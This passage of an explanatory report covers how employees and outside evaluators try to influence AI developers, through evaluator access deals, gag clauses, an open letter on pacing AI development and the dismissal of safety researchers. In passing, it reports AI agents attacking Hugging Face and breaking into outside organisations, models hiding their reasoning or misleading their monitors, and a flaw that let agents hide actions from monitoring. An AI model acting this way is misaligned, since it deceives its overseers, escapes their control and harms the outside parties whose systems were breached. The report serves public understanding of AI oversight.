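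Not every evaluator gets the same terms as METR. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at that level with a review of one chapter of the August Risk Report. CNA reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over publication, and that Anthropic later became more open during its talks with evaluators.

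### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's pilot was earlier and much smaller, running from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on company devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

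The outside evaluators found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked this. The evaluators therefore seem to have changed something at OpenAI, but its own security staff wanted the same result.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed trade secrets or material that would embarrass it.

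People at OpenAI had also disagreed about how much access to give METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Glaese wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while the safety researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would see too little, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. It later dismissed Korbak, for reasons he disputes.

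On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire fell short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noted that they were short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limited whom the evaluators could talk to. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which was looser than Altman's promise, and did not mention the promise.

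OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns only from talking to employees, though it can say so if OpenAI refuses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it had proposed.

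Both developers choose their evaluators, who may hesitate to publish something that would lose them their access. METR can take that risk more easily than most because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update. The companies also have some reason to fear leaks. Earlier in the year, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

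None of the four assessments at OpenAI examines whether the company follows its own safety rules and commitments, a check that thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices. An OpenAI governance employee who thinks a colleague has broken the Preparedness Framework can use the company's internal channels or go to the authorities, but OpenAI has no embedded evaluator assigned to check compliance.

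## Petitions, resignations and dismissals

Employees who can't change a decision through internal channels can still organise colleagues, complain in public or resign. These options don't require a formal role in the company's decisions, so they are open to societal-impact researchers as well as testers. Open dissent has quickly changed some company policies, particularly on what former staff may say. It is much less clear whether dissent has changed how fast companies develop AI.

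### Why companies listen

AI developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers. In a 2025 recruiting battle, pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Wiblin thinks companies fear their staff will conclude that they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep staff and hire more.

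Whether a company gives in depends partly on how many people it expects to lose. Suppose a disputed product would earn $300 million, 50 researchers threaten to leave over it, and replacing each one would cost $10 million in pay and lost time. If managers expect all 50 to leave, they should drop the product, because replacing them would cost $500 million. If they expect only ten to leave, the cost is $100 million and they should proceed. The break-even point is 30 departures. Managers can learn from a petition with 50 names that 50 people disagree, but they learn little about how many would leave, because signing requires little sacrifice. A resignation is more convincing because the person has already given something up.

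Researchers who build models have the most leverage. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees won Sam Altman's reinstatement as chief executive by threatening to leave. A dozen policy analysts could not have done the same, so governance and societal-impact staff gain a great deal of leverage when engineers join them.

Job candidates can apply pressure too. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite the practice to show they fit Anthropic's culture, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much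 it matters. Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't name a rival that changed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For a long-serving employee it could be worth millions of dollars. The arrangement ended within a week of becoming public:

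- In April, Daniel Kokotajlo left and refused to sign. He said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. The New York Times later put the stake at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.
- On 17 May, Vox published the terms. Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that week, so journalists were already asking why safety staff were going.
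- On 18 May, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that staff had been correcting the exit paperwork for about a month. He invited worried former employees to contact him.
- On 22 May, Vox published company documents. They included papers from April 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity.
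- On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

OpenAI moved almost all the way to the position Kokotajlo had already taken. The company may already have been correcting its paperwork, but a correction that began in mid-April would have started around the time he refused to sign. Such a correction also doesn't explain why OpenAI went further in late May. On 18 May Altman was offering to help former employees who came to him. Five days later, after Vox had published the documents, OpenAI released nearly all former employees at once. Publicity widened the concession and probably brought it forward.

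The clause was easier to challenge than a product launch, because dropping it cost OpenAI no revenue and the threat to equity affected engineers with no particular interest in safety. Still, the change made later criticism possible. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies not to use such agreements to suppress criticism about risks.

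### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Some of DeepMind's British staff were still under a similar promise more than two years later. Sofia Liguori, one of the researchers who resigned over military work, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that staff then checked their own contracts, some found the same clause, and dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform.

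On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" removed the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and new hires still must not disparage Google while they work there.

Kirsch said he had already raised the clause privately in September, in a formal protected disclosure (a report made under British whistleblowing law), and that nothing had changed. After he and Liguori went public, Google made its first concession within nine days. This allows an unusually direct comparison of private and public complaints, because the same person made the same complaint to the same company both ways. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a month is a short time to rewrite contracts and Google may have changed the terms for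 new hires before the protest.

Google's concession is also weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the obligation, while Google has told its staff that it won't use a clause that remains in their contracts, so a later executive could decide to use it. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, but protected disclosures cover only certain subjects, such as crimes and dangers to health and safety. A researcher who merely thinks a launch is unwise may have no protection. One employee told The Washington Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, the clause's purpose was basically to intimidate people.

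### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

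This was a modest request. Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was for a means of slowing down later, and people could sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet. That helps explain the number of signatures. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that one internet user saved on launch day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them (24%) anonymous. It is striking that so many withheld their names from a letter that their own executives were signing, though some may simply have disliked attention.

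OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter immediately. OpenAI said that AI development might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

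| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish the letter |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations |
| Late August | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
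| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay and other measures |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He said a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that current models were capable enough to study, so another year or two would be useful. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators but left the slowing to coordination between companies and governments.

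Anthropic took its first steps to slow itself down on 30 November. Besides the training delay of at least six weeks and the trial 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor, it postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one while testing continued. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, smaller research projects are continuing during the training delay, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the more than 100 employees now moving to safety and security work include some senior technical leaders, and that those who moved earlier came mostly from the teams that train and run models.

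Of these measures, the staff transfers and the training delay are the greatest burden, and the waiting period is a small one. If a company takes 90 days to get from one model to a better one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. The effect would probably be smaller, because engineers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 150 and 180 days and slow progress by 40% to 50%. METR had estimated earlier in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On these figures, the legal minimum might roughly undo that acceleration, while the 14-day wait would offset only a small part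 of it.

### Whether the letter caused the slowdown

The letter preceded the September essay by six weeks and the training delay by four months, but the leaders' own views predated it. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

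The signatures also make it hard to treat the letter as pressure from employees on leadership, because at Anthropic the people who could grant the request were among those making it. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed, including Amodei, and any four of them can direct the founders' majority of votes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed.

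Anthropic then moved in the letter's general direction, though the signatories had asked for the government to help build tools for the whole industry. They expressly said that companies were under pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's move was closest to a personal comment that John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added to his signature. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, and a trial waiting period might be an early version of one. Amodei also welcomed the government's new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline does not slow AI development.

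The case for the letter is weakest on the third test, whether other motives suffice. Amodei gave two reasons for his September position: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He linked to the letter but did not say that it had persuaded him. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed by the end of September that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the November delay. If he is right, the delay was not a direct response to a new breach at Anthropic, but the summer's incidents had already shaped his thinking.

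The government also put pressure on AI companies. It had suspended two of Anthropic's models and, according to Fortune (2026), forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Executives facing this pressure may prefer agreed rules on pace to unpredictable orders.

Commercial motives explain some of Amodei's actions better than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that many read the September essay as marketing for the share sale, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Neither motive explains the November delay as well. Anthropic had already sold the shares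 by then, and it was delaying its own model with no promise that rivals would do the same. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that.

The letter may still have contributed. Schulman signed because he thought it would establish common knowledge, meaning that signatories would know how many others shared their concern and that the others knew this too. An executive who already wanted to slow down could then expect support from staff and would know that counterparts at rival companies had signed the same text. Altman said in September that pacing had been a major topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A successful petition would lead to such discussion, but so would an attack by the company's own agents.

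Coxon's resignation may also have had influence, since it came only days before Amodei's essay. He warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, and the warning spread widely. He called METR's investigation a "bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to Hindustan Times, so the attack that influenced Amodei also prompted the resignation. Outsiders cannot separate the staff's effect from the attack's without an account of Anthropic's internal discussions between July and November.

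### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about their companies' most advanced internal models, according to a summary in Business Standard. Some models appeared to conceal their reasoning or to give misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Some researchers thought companies might have to restrict access to their most capable systems, and others questioned whether training should continue before safety methods improved.

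Anthropic's postponement of some releases is consistent with these doubts. Amodei said the postponed models had not met the company's standards for more capable systems. But the researchers were anonymous, and it is unclear whether they worked on those models, had any say in the decision, or raised their doubts only after managers had made it. If Anthropic named the tests that the models failed and the staff who ran them, this could be a better example of influence than the letter.

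### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. All three had argued inside the company for keeping models' reasoning visible and for working with outside safety organisations. Wang had also signed the July letter.

Over the summer, staff at several companies had discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt them, Hindustan Times reported. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak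 to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the text.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed them.

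| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unsanctioned channels | He was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and leaked nothing |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

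OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's account in a 9 October statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full. They said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman added that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account itself.

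The researchers had published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies the day before. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of The Information's story. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni, who wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

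Neither side has proved its case. OpenAI has not said publicly what the larger breach was, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. But the researchers have no document showing that their views on safety were the reason for the dismissals, and they may not know everything the investigators found. The published story also gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to look for a leak. Wiblin thinks the differing explanations made the stated reasons look like a pretext, but three people investigated together could have broken different rules.

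A leak investigation can affect safety staff most, even if nobody intends that. Investigators start with the people who talk most to outsiders, and at OpenAI those included the researchers whose job was to work with METR. Suppose one employee in 50 has broken some rule on sensitive information, and investigators examine 100 people, all of whom deal with outside safety groups. They would expect to find two violators. The company could truthfully say that it dismissed them for breaking a rule, but the dismissals would still remove people who had raised concerns.

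In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Both had worked on Superalignment, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comments. That is his own account, but it closely resembles Balesni's.

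The effect on remaining staff is the same whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Wang warned those still at the company that "you could be next, without being told why". Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would address this fear with little effort, and would also help OpenAI show that any future dismissal was fair.

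OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators in November, as the researchers had asked. But it had said in its October statement that it was already finalising the contracts, so little of this can be credited to the open letter.

### Staying or leaving

Amodei makes the main case for working inside a developer, arguing that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, so careful people should be among its builders. He also argues that a company that shows safeguards are practical can push rivals to adopt them by competing for staff and customers, a process he calls a "race to the top". On this view, a cautious researcher who leaves the industry gives up a chance to improve practices that others will copy.

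Zvi objects that running this race also means building ever more powerful AI, which encourages rivals to do the same. He believes Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, and if so, getting rivals to match them does little to make up for this. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. The dispute is largely over whether careful engineering can make the risks very small. Employees have good reason to stay if they think it can, but otherwise they may be helping to build the AI they fear.

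Those who left often gave the narrower reason that they no longer trusted a particular company. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Leike, a safety researcher, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time and had finally "reached a breaking point". He then joined a competitor, Anthropic, where he signed the July letter.

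Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave, but that an organisation loses its most effective critics if they leave too readily. OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits the second point. Of the ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for Superalignment research, only three remained by the following May, according to Transformer. Each departure may have made sense for the person leaving, but fewer people were left to object to the next decision.

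A resignation is also hard to repeat. It brings a few days of attention, but the former employee loses access to unreleased models and internal plans, so what they know goes out of date. Someone who stays keeps that access but can usually reveal little of what they learn. Leaving therefore makes most sense when someone has something important to say that their employer won't allow, or has lost any realistic chance of affecting decisions. David Robinson gave roughly the second reason for leaving OpenAI. Miles Brundage had given mostly the first, though he also told his remaining colleagues in October 2024 that they probably overestimated the risk of speaking up. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang two years later, and staff there may now find his assurance harder to believe.
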